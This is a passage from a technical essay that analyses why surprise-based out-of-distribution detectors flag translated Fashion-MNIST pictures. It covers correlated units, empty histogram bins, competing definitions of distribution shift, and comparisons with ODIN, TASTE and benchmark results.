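This could explain why so many more pictures cross the threshold at three pixels than at one. Zeiler and Fergus found that their network's penultimate activations changed almost in proportion to the size of the shift. If the same is true for pictures of garments, δ is three times as large at three pixels as at one, and the average increase in surprise is nine times as large.

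But this pattern can't continue for long. For Marhaba's T-shirts labelled as shirts, the best cut-off rose from about 1.0 standard deviations above the training mean at three pixels to 3.6 at eleven. That is less than a fourfold increase, whereas growth with the square of the distance would be more than thirteenfold. The activations probably stop drifting in proportion to the shift, and each unit's contribution to CPL has an upper limit.

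The formula also assumes that the spread of each unit's activations stays the same. If the standard deviation changes from 1 to s, the average score changes by

n(δ² + s² − 1) / 2

For example, if δ and s are both 0.5, the average score falls even though the mean of every unit has moved by half a standard deviation. Large shifts might leave so little of each garment in view that different garments produce similar activations, which would lower the average score in this way. This may be why some of the networks flag few pictures at 15 pixels.

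### Units that vary together

Real penultimate units are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that every pair of units has a correlation of ρ and that their activations are jointly normal. The covariance of z_i² and z_j² is then 2ρ². Adding these covariances for all pairs gives the score a variance of

(n/2) (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

The average increase is still nδ²/2, because correlation does not affect the mean of a sum. The earlier formula therefore still works if we replace n by an effective number of units:

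n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

If the correlations differ between pairs, ρ² is the average of their squares, so negative correlations count as much as positive ones. The table shows how far the units must move for the average image to reach 3 sigma.

| Correlation | n_eff, 128 units | δ, 128 units | n_eff, 1,024 units | δ, 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 0.61 | 1,024 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 0.75 | 91 | 0.67 |
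| 0.2 | 21 | 0.96 | 24 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.15 | 11 | 1.13 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the advantage of a wide layer. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ², so at a correlation of 0.2, a layer of any width is equivalent to at most 25 independent units.

We can roughly estimate ρ from the scores that Merlo and colleagues report. Their network was probably a v0, with 1,024 penultimate units. If the units were independent and normal, the training scores of each class would have a standard deviation of 22.6, assuming natural logarithms. The actual standard deviations range from 115 for ankle boots to 208 for T-shirts and tops. If correlation alone accounts for the difference, ρ is between 0.16 and 0.29, and the average picture reaches 3 sigma when δ is between about 0.8 and 1.1.

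On this estimate, a typical unit has to move by about one standard deviation rather than a third of one. Small changes still add up, but much less than they would if the units were independent. The estimate is rough because skewed activations could also widen the spread of the scores.

The average scores show that the normal distribution describes these units poorly. A normally distributed unit with bins one standard deviation wide would add about 1.4 to the average training score, so 1,024 of them would add about 1,450. The actual class averages are between 437 and 595, or roughly 0.5 per unit. A unit would add that much if 80% of its activations fell into one bin and 20% into another. This fits Merlo and colleagues' description of the activations as "highly skewed and highly sparse", and suggests that many units are inactive for most pictures of a class.

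A score based on the covariance matrix, such as the Mahalanobis distance, would not count the same change in correlated units repeatedly. But the matrix is hard to estimate, and Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc warn in *Out-of-distribution Detection* that researchers often have too few images to do so. Their example is the image classifier ResNet-101, whose last two layers have 2,048 and 1,024 features, with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 images available per class.

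### Empty bins

In a layer with many silent units, a few activations in empty bins can matter more than small changes across all units. Suppose ε, the unreported probability that CPL assigns to an empty bin, is 10⁻⁶. Each activation in an empty bin then contributes 13.8, about 13.3 more than an average unit.

In Merlo and colleagues' network, the 3-sigma threshold is 346 above the mean for ankle boots and 624 above it for T-shirts and tops. An otherwise average picture would therefore cross the threshold if about 26 to 47 of its activations, or 2.5% to 4.6% of a layer with 1,024 units, fell into empty bins. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰, about 15 to 28 would be enough.

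An activation can fall into an empty bin without being extreme. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 5,940 of 6,000 training shirts and 1 for the other 60. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so its bins are about 0.1 wide, and those between 0.1 and 1 are empty. If a shifted shirt produces an activation of 0.5, it receives the full penalty, although the training shirts produced both lower and higher values. Real activations would be more varied than this, but a rarely active unit still has few values to fill many narrow bins. Merlo and colleagues mention the option of halving the bin width to estimate the distributions more finely, which would leave even more gaps.

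Their results also suggest roughly how often ordinary pictures fall into empty bins. Depending on the class, test pictures score on average 13 to 39 higher than training pictures. If empty bins caused the entire difference, an ordinary new picture would have one to three of them at ε = 10⁻⁶. Pictures of random pixels that the network labels as trousers score on average 2,124 higher than training pictures of trousers, equivalent to about 160 empty bins.

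A shifted garment needs far fewer empty bins than that to cross the threshold, so empty bins could plausibly explain many of the flags. But we can't tell how many the shifted pictures have, because the published scores are totals over all the units.

### When the predicted class changes

When a shift changes the predicted label, a surprise score based on the predicted class compares the image with a different set of training images, so the score may rise or fall.

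A picture can cross the threshold without this change of reference. After a three-pixel shift, Marhaba's ten networks flag about half of the pictures they still label correctly, and the reference class for these pictures has not changed.

Her results for an adversarial attack that altered pictures to make the network assign them to a chosen class show how much that class can matter. For sandals labelled as trousers, the best cut-off put 99.8% of the altered pictures on one side and 99.8% of the training trousers on the other. For T-shirts labelled as shirts, both figures were 51%, barely better than chance. An altered picture can therefore be hard to tell apart from the training pictures in its new class if that class is similar to its original one.

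T-shirts that were shifted by three pixels and labelled as shirts looked unusual, and the best cut-off separated 84.6% of them from the training shirts. Both comparisons involve the same two classes and the same network structure, so the change of reference class alone can't explain the higher surprise of the shifted pictures. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because the attack changed each picture specifically to make the network label it as a shirt.

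### Tests that keep the network unchanged

Several of these explanations could be tested on the networks Marhaba had already trained, because each test in the table changes the images or the score but not the weights.

| Test | Possible cause | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the rows and columns that a shift would cut off, without moving the garment | Missing parts | Surprise rises almost as much as after the shift |
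| Shift pictures by two and four pixels as well as by odd distances | Downsampling | Surprise is lower at even distances than the trend at odd distances suggests |
| Calculate CPL from random subsets of the units | Accumulation over many units | Fewer shifted pictures cross the threshold |
| Raise ε to 1/6,000, or leave out the contributions of empty bins | Empty bins | Fewer shifted pictures cross the threshold |
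| Compare misclassified pictures with both the true and the predicted class | Change of reference class | The two scores lead to different verdicts |
| Add shifted pictures to the histograms | Fixed framing of the training pictures | Fewer shifted pictures cross the threshold |

A test that changes how the score is calculated needs new thresholds from the training images. With the old thresholds, using fewer units, for example, would lower every score and make all the images look less surprising.

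The test with random subsets could also show how strongly correlation limits accumulation. Going from 1,024 units to 128 reduces the average increase, measured in standard deviations, by 65% if the units are independent, but by only 7% if their correlation is 0.2.

### Tests that need new networks

A researcher could place each 28 by 28 picture in the middle of a 36 by 36 black frame and train a new network on the result. The garments would stay the same size and could move up to four pixels in any direction without being cropped. If a three-pixel shift still put about half of the pictures above the threshold, the change in position would be enough to explain the effect. Shrinking the garments to 20 by 20 pixels, as in MNIST, would be a less exact test, because a one-pixel shift would be a larger fraction of the garment.

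Replacing v0's flattened readout with global average pooling would reduce its 64 final feature maps to 64 numbers. If CPL used these numbers directly, the test would change the number of units as well as the readout. Adding a dense layer of 1,024 units after the pooling would keep the width the same. That layer's activations would depend on position only through the 64 averages, so the pooling would probably reduce the surprise caused by a shift, but downsampling could still cause some.

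Training on shifted pictures, or shift augmentation, can change both the network and the pictures from which CPL builds its histograms. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to test an ordinary network and an augmented one, each with histograms from unshifted pictures and with histograms that include shifted ones. If the augmented network rarely flags shifted pictures even with the unshifted histograms, its activations have become steadier. If the ordinary network also rarely flags them once the histograms include shifted pictures, the absence of such pictures from the original histograms is enough to explain the flags.

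A network whose labels change less when an image shifts does not necessarily have steadier activations. Biscione and Bowers's networks learned to keep both steady, but the class scores of Moskalev and colleagues' augmented network still changed considerably.

Wider histograms could also make the detector accept shifted pictures that the network mislabels. The test should count these mislabeled pictures separately, because flagging fewer pictures would not always be an improvement.

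Marhaba's results are weak evidence against a strong effect of the penultimate layer's width. Her five retrained copies of v0 all have 1,024 units in that layer, while eight of her ten structures have fewer. Yet at shifts of one and three pixels, the five copies flag a smaller share of pictures than the ten structures do on average. The structures also differ in depth, filters and dropout, which could hide an effect of width. The clearest test would train versions of v0 that differ only in the width of that layer.

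Tests that need new networks would each require several training runs. Weiss and colleagues found that surprise scores vary between runs of the same classifier, and Marhaba's five copies of v0 differed by up to 18 percentage points at some shifts. A ten-point difference between one flattened network and one pooled network could therefore be due to chance.

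## Whether a shifted picture is really out of distribution

Shifting a picture of a shirt puts a familiar object in an unusual position. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the shifted picture, and some detectors flag a given shift while others do not.

### Familiar classes and new classes

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates two ways new pictures can differ from the training pictures. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the pictures changes but the probability of each label given the picture does not. In a semantic shift, the new pictures include classes that were not in the training set. "Shift" in both terms means a change of distribution, not a movement of the picture. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so a picture can show either shift or both. For a Fashion-MNIST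 classifier, a centred hat is a semantic shift, a shirt moved three pixels is a covariate shift, and a hat moved three pixels is both.

Translation counts as covariate shift only while enough of the object stays in view to identify it. After Marhaba's largest shift, 15 pixels, the type of garment may no longer be recognizable, and the label then describes only the original image.

Calling translation a covariate shift doesn't settle whether the shifted image is out of distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition under which, roughly, a distribution is out of distribution if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has none. It also treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because "dog" is one of the training labels.

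These two rules can conflict for a shifted garment. Xiao and colleagues framed the pictures so that every garment should touch either both the top and bottom edges or both the left and right edges. A diagonal shift with blank filling empties one horizontal edge and one vertical edge, so no picture shifted this way can meet this condition. If the framing worked without exception, all of these pictures lie where the training distribution has no probability, which makes them out of distribution by the formal definition, though they are still in distribution by the rule about labels.

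### What a detector should flag

One view is that a detector should flag any picture unlike the training pictures, because the classifier's accuracy on such pictures is unknown. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system that operates at night. Every object may belong to a familiar category, but the system will probably perform worse, and its accuracy at night can't be predicted from its accuracy on daytime pictures. Marhaba's No-Harm measure fits this view, since it counts every flag as harmless.

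Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that rejecting images because of covariate shift contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training distribution. If a classifier can recognize a shirt in a new position, a detector that rejects the picture prevents that ability from being used. They want detectors to tolerate covariate shift and flag only semantic shift.

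Other researchers also want detectors to ignore harmless changes, but they define harm by the classifier's errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call this approach failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*. A picture counts as in distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out of distribution otherwise, so its status can differ between networks.

The table applies the three standards to pictures that a Fashion-MNIST classifier might receive.

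| Picture | Flag anything unfamiliar | Flag new classes | Flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted shirt, labelled "Shirt" | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Shifted shirt, labelled "Coat" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Centred shirt, labelled "Coat" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Centred hat, whatever the label | Flag | Flag | Flag |

How well Marhaba's detector works depends on which standard we use. After a three-pixel shift, her ten structures flag 57% of pictures on average. Under the first standard, these flags are correct and the detector misses the other 43%. Under the second, all the flags are false alarms. Under the third, about two in five flags are false alarms, because the network had labelled those pictures correctly.

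Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone has measured the classifier's accuracy on shifted pictures. If it is still accurate on pictures shifted by three pixels, unknown accuracy is no longer a reason to call those pictures out of distribution. Without such a measurement, treating them as in distribution means trusting labels that nobody has checked.

### Full-spectrum benchmarks

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, compared more than 30 detection methods in a common test. Version 1.5 covers 40 and adds a full-spectrum test. In the standard test, a detector must separate ordinary pictures of known classes from pictures of new classes. In the full-spectrum test, it must also treat covariate-shifted pictures of known classes as normal, so it loses points if it rates a blurred picture of a dog as more abnormal than a clear photograph of an unknown animal.

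Zhang and colleagues took these added pictures from three variants of ImageNet. One contains 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, another shows the classes in different artistic styles, and the third is a new sample of photographs. They report that the full-spectrum test is a significant challenge for all current approaches. A later method, in *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), is reportedly strong on the 200-class version of the test, which also uses corruptions, styles and natural variation. None of these variants simply moves the picture, so the results don't show how well a detector tolerates translation.

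Yang, Zhou and Liu's method, SEM, may not help with translation either. To cancel the effect of style, it combines a score from high-level features, which reflect both content and appearance, with a score from low-level statistics, which reflect only style. Moving a shirt changes its position but hardly affects its style, so the second score may have little to cancel.

*ImageNet-OOD* compares the two kinds of change more directly. Its 31,807 photographs come from 637 classes outside the usual 1,000, but they have the same source as the ordinary ImageNet pictures, which keeps differences in appearance small. Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, and the table gives average AUCs for five of the scores. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the predicted class, and low values count as abnormal. The energy score also uses only the class scores. ViM,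 the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score use penultimate activations.

| Score | New classes against ordinary pictures | New classes against sketches of known classes | Errors and new classes against correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
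| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

Every value in the middle column is below 0.5, so all five scores usually rate a sketch of a known object as more abnormal than a photograph of an unknown one. The nearest-neighbour score does so about 74% of the time. The simple softmax score does so least often and is also the best at finding errors.

These results matter for surprise scores because two of the scores that react most strongly to appearance, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour, compare penultimate activations with a training record, as CPL does. But Yang and colleagues did not test CPL or translations, and a sketch differs from a photograph far more than a shifted photograph does.

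They also give one example of a geometric change. A ResNet-50 recognized an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and the picture ranked as more normal than 99% of the new-class photographs on every score. After they zoomed in, the network was still 98% confident, and the picture still ranked above 95.3% of the new-class photographs on the softmax score, but above only 83.7% on the energy score and 61.6% on ViM. Although this is only one picture, it shows how much a score can change when the label and prediction stay the same.

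Some of this sensitivity appears without training. In five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, the detectors tended to rate blurred pictures as abnormal and noisy ones as normal. A random network has no training distribution, so this tendency must come from the network's structure and the scores.

### Scores based on the output

A shift changes the maximum softmax probability only if it changes the differences between class scores. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probability unchanged, as does any change in the penultimate activations that cancels out in the last layer. CPL could respond to both kinds of change.

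In the earlier example, a shift reduced a shirt's maximum probability from 95% to 62%. A detector with a threshold of 80% would flag the shifted picture, even though the predicted label is still correct. If the shift had instead swapped the class scores of "Shirt" and "Coat", the maximum would have stayed at 95%. The detector would then accept a wrong label, because the maximum probability measures only how strongly the classifier favors one class.

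ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes this score in two ways. It divides every class score by a temperature T, often 1,000, before computing the softmax. It also alters each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the resulting maximum:

x̃ = x − ε sign(−∇_x log S(x; T))

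where S(x; T) is the maximum softmax probability at temperature T. The detector then uses S(x̃; T). Liang and colleagues found that this nudge tends to raise the score of familiar pictures more than that of unfamiliar ones.

At a high temperature, the exponentials are nearly linear. With N classes, a highest class score of z_max and a mean class score of z̄, the maximum is approximately

S ≈ (1/N) [1 + (z_max − z̄)/T]

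ODIN therefore mainly measures how far the winning class's score is above the average score, while the ordinary softmax score depends mostly on the closest rivals. Suppose the scores for "Shirt" and "Coat" stay at 5 and 2, but a shift raises the other eight from −5 to −1. The highest softmax probability falls only from 95% to 93%. The gap between the winning score and the average falls from 8.3 to 5.1, so the ODIN score changes much more, ignoring any effect of the pixel adjustment.

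Liang and colleagues tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, setting thresholds so that each detection method accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The softmax score also accepted 34.7% of pictures cropped from a different dataset, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. However, they had tuned ODIN's T and ε on 1,000 pictures from each foreign dataset, and some of their other test datasets contained resized pictures. Zhang and colleagues excluded two such datasets from OpenOOD because visible artefacts made detection too easy.

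Whether ODIN does better than the softmax score depends on the pictures it has to detect. On OpenOOD's harder CIFAR-10 test, where the new classes resemble the known ones, ODIN's AUC was 0.829, compared with 0.880 for the softmax score. On the easier ImageNet test, ODIN's AUC was 0.895, compared with 0.852.

### TASTE and the shifted digits

*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) reports a case that looks like the opposite of Marhaba's. Shifting handwritten digits changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the paper's score, while rotating them reduced accuracy and raised the score.

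TASTE is designed to respond only to changes in the data that affect the model. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class and p the density of the training pictures. The score starts from the quantity

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) lists how quickly the class probability changes with each pixel, and Δf(x) is the sum of its second derivatives. The vector ∇log p(x) points towards more probable pictures. Since p is unknown, a second network estimates this vector. Kozyra and Reinert then subtract the average of r over training pictures, so the score is centred on zero for normal data.

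The one-dimensional case shows why the score depends on the model. Let q be the density of the test data. If we average r over q and integrate the first term by parts, assuming that q f′ vanishes far away, we get

∫ q [f″ + (log p)′ f′] dx = −∫ q f′ [(log q)′ − (log p)′] dx

The right-hand side is zero if q equals p. It is also zero if f′ is zero wherever the two distributions differ, since the model is then insensitive to the difference.

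For example, let p be a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and let the model be f(x) = x₂ − x₁. Then ∇f is (−1, 1), Δf is zero and ∇log p(x) is −x, so r(x) = x₁ − x₂. Moving the data 10 units along (1, 1) leaves the average of r at zero and the model's output unchanged. Moving it the same distance along (1, −1) raises the average of r to about 14.1. Kozyra and Reinert found the same pattern with a small trained network, while a likelihood score was nearly the same for shifts in every direction.

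Each 28 by 28 MNIST picture was placed in a 64 by 64 black frame before training and testing, so that shifts would not remove any content. If the digits sit in the middle of the frame, they can move at least 18 pixels in any direction without loss. The test sets used maximum shifts of 0, 2, 4 pixels and so on, with each shift drawn at random from a square of that radius. The rotations ran from −90 to 72 degrees.

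The average score stayed near zero for the shifted digits but rose steadily as the digits were rotated further and accuracy fell. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish the harmless shifts from the harmful rotations. The average score also rose when Kozyra and Reinert replaced up to a fifth of the digits with Fashion-MNIST pictures, so it can detect new classes.

### Why the garments gave a different result

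Marhaba's networks fell to 44% accuracy after a three-pixel shift, while the digit classifier's accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of score, so this part of the difference between the results must come from the pictures or the networks.

The digits had room to move within the frame, and the garments did not. But even with ample room on Biscione and Bowers's large black canvas, VGG16 failed at new locations without earlier training. Global average pooling largely fixed this.

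Kozyra and Reinert's classifier follows the style of AlexNet but includes this kind of pooling. It has five 3 by 3 convolutional layers, with average pooling that reduces the maps to 32 by 32 and then 16 by 16. It then averages each map to a single number and passes these numbers to the dense layers. Apart from border effects, shifting the image by a multiple of four pixels in each direction cannot change these numbers. For other shifts, the change is probably small because average pooling blurs as it downsamples. Marhaba's networks flatten their last maps instead of averaging them.

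The network is therefore probably the main reason accuracy stayed stable, while the wide margin prevented the loss of content. CPL would probably have stayed nearly constant on this classifier too, because its penultimate activations depend on position only through the averaged maps. Kozyra and Reinert attribute the result to the approximate translation invariance of convolutional networks. That explanation is too broad, because Marhaba's networks are also convolutional.

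The estimate of ∇log p also makes a flat response likely. The network that produces it has four 3 by 3 convolutional layers and no downsampling, so each output depends on a patch of only 9 by 9 pixels. Away from the borders, it can't represent the fact that the training digits are always in the middle. If a digit moves, the estimated vector moves with it. If the classifier's output stays the same, ∇f moves too, so their product adds up to the same number and the score stays flat.

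The two studies also measure different things. For the digits, Kozyra and Reinert averaged positive and negative scores over a whole test set, while Marhaba counted individual pictures above a threshold. Two shifted pictures with scores of 3 and −3 average to zero, even though a detector might flag both. A flat average therefore doesn't establish that individual scores were stable, although the structure of the networks suggests that most were here.

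A researcher could compute TASTE alongside CPL in the earlier tests of margin and pooling to separate the remaining causes. TASTE would probably respond to shifts in a flattened network, because the shifts change the class probabilities.

### The same shift under several detectors

Kozyra and Reinert's other experiments show that translation can change their score. They used a ResNet-18 to test individual pictures from CIFAR-10-P, a set of small photographs altered by perturbations such as shifts and rotations. The table gives the AUC for separating these pictures from ordinary ones.

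| Score | Translation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| Energy | 0.688 | 0.735 |
| ODIN | 0.630 | 0.598 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.611 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.639 | 0.684 |
| TASTE | 0.632 | 0.682 |

On all six scores, shifted pictures tend to look more abnormal than ordinary ones, but by different amounts. Only ODIN responds more to translation than to rotation. The Mahalanobis distance responds least to translation, even though it is computed from the penultimate layer, so a score based on activations isn't always more sensitive to translation than one based on the output. Since the AUCs are all well below 1, a threshold that accepts most ordinary pictures would also accept many shifted ones.

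The benchmark counts a high AUC as a success, so detectors score higher for flagging translated pictures. Elsewhere in the paper, Kozyra and Reinert describe translations as largely harmless for convolutional networks. By the standard of full-spectrum detection, an AUC near 0.5 would be better if the classifier still labeled the pictures correctly. The table doesn't separate correct predictions from errors, so we can't tell how many flags would have been useful.

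### Transformations as a test of the picture

A detector can also transform a picture on purpose and use the network's response to judge whether the original is abnormal. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) trains a network on normal pictures to recognize which combination of flip, shift and quarter turn has been applied. At test time, the detector applies the same transformations to a new picture and counts it as abnormal if the network has trouble recognizing them.

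This task requires a network that is sensitive to position, because one with built-in translation invariance could not tell a shifted copy from an unshifted one. If a normal garment arrives already displaced in a way that resembles one of the training shifts, the network may predict a shift that the detector did not apply, and the detector would then tend to flag the garment.

RotPred, a related method, trains a classifier to recognize rotations alongside its usual classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with new classes that resemble the known ones, RotPred had an AUC of 0.927 on CIFAR-10, well above the softmax score's 0.880. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, which has larger pictures, its AUC was 0.816, slightly below the softmax score's 0.833.

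Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, left the classifier as it was and measured how much its output changed. They expected correct predictions to be more stable than wrong ones. Their simplest detector compares the class probabilities for a picture x and a transformed copy t(x) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_k P(k | x) log [P(k | x) / P(k | t(x))]

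D is zero if the probabilities are identical. For the shirt whose probability fell from 95% to 62%, with "Coat" taking nearly all the rest, D is about 0.31. The detector reports a likely error if D exceeds a threshold.

The full method uses five transformations: a left-right flip, a slight horizontal blur, conversion to grey, stronger contrast and a change in brightness values. A small second network receives the highest class scores for the original and the corresponding scores for the transformed copies, and learns to predict whether the classifier's label for the original is wrong. Its training pictures come from outside the classifier's training set.

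On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the softmax score detected errors with an AUC of 0.807. The second network reached 0.813 with the original picture alone and 0.846 with all the transformed copies, so most of the gain came from the copies. When two classes were withheld from training and used as novel pictures, the average AUC rose from 0.716 without the copies to 0.762 with them. This experiment also counted misclassified pictures of known classes as novel, so its AUC reflects the detection of both novelty and error.

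They did not test translations, but other evidence suggests that small shifts could serve the same purpose. Azulay and Weiss found that labels were most stable for typical photographs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' models were more often right when their answers stayed constant. The shift would have to suit the network, however. In a network with built-in shift invariance, D would be zero whether the label was correct or not. In Marhaba's networks, a three-pixel shift disturbs so many correct predictions that instability would be weak evidence that the original label was wrong.

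### What a flag on a shifted picture means

When CPL flags a picture, its activations are unusual for one class in one network. The flag doesn't establish that the picture shows a new class or that it has been shifted. Moving a familiar garment can be enough to cause a flag, but ordinary pictures are sometimes flagged too. If 5% of incoming pictures were shifted by three pixels and the rest were ordinary, only about four in ten flags would come from shifted pictures, given Marhaba's average flag rates of 57.1% for shifted pictures and 4.3% for ordinary ones.

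Whether a flagged image is more likely to be misclassified depends on the size of the shift. These figures come from the averages for her ten structures at the 3-sigma threshold.

| Shift in pixels | Errors among all pictures | Errors among flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 22% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 60% |
| 11 | 91.9% | 92% |

After a one-pixel shift, the probability of an error more than doubles when the detector flags the picture, but after the larger shifts it rises only a little. A user who knows that a picture has moved by eleven pixels should distrust the label whether or not the detector flags it.

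The user can often check whether the garment's position caused the high score by moving it back to the centre and running the network again. If the score falls below the threshold, the position was at least part of the cause, though the label may still be wrong. If the score stays high, the cause may be an unusual garment, a new class, or a missing part that the shift cut off and recentring can't restore.

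To decide what to do with such flags, a designer needs to test the network on labelled pictures that cover the range of shifts that will occur in use. If the network classifies them accurately, the designer can add shifted pictures to the training record so that fewer of them trigger a flag. If it does not, as with Marhaba's networks after a three-pixel shift, it would be better to recentre the pictures or retrain the network first.
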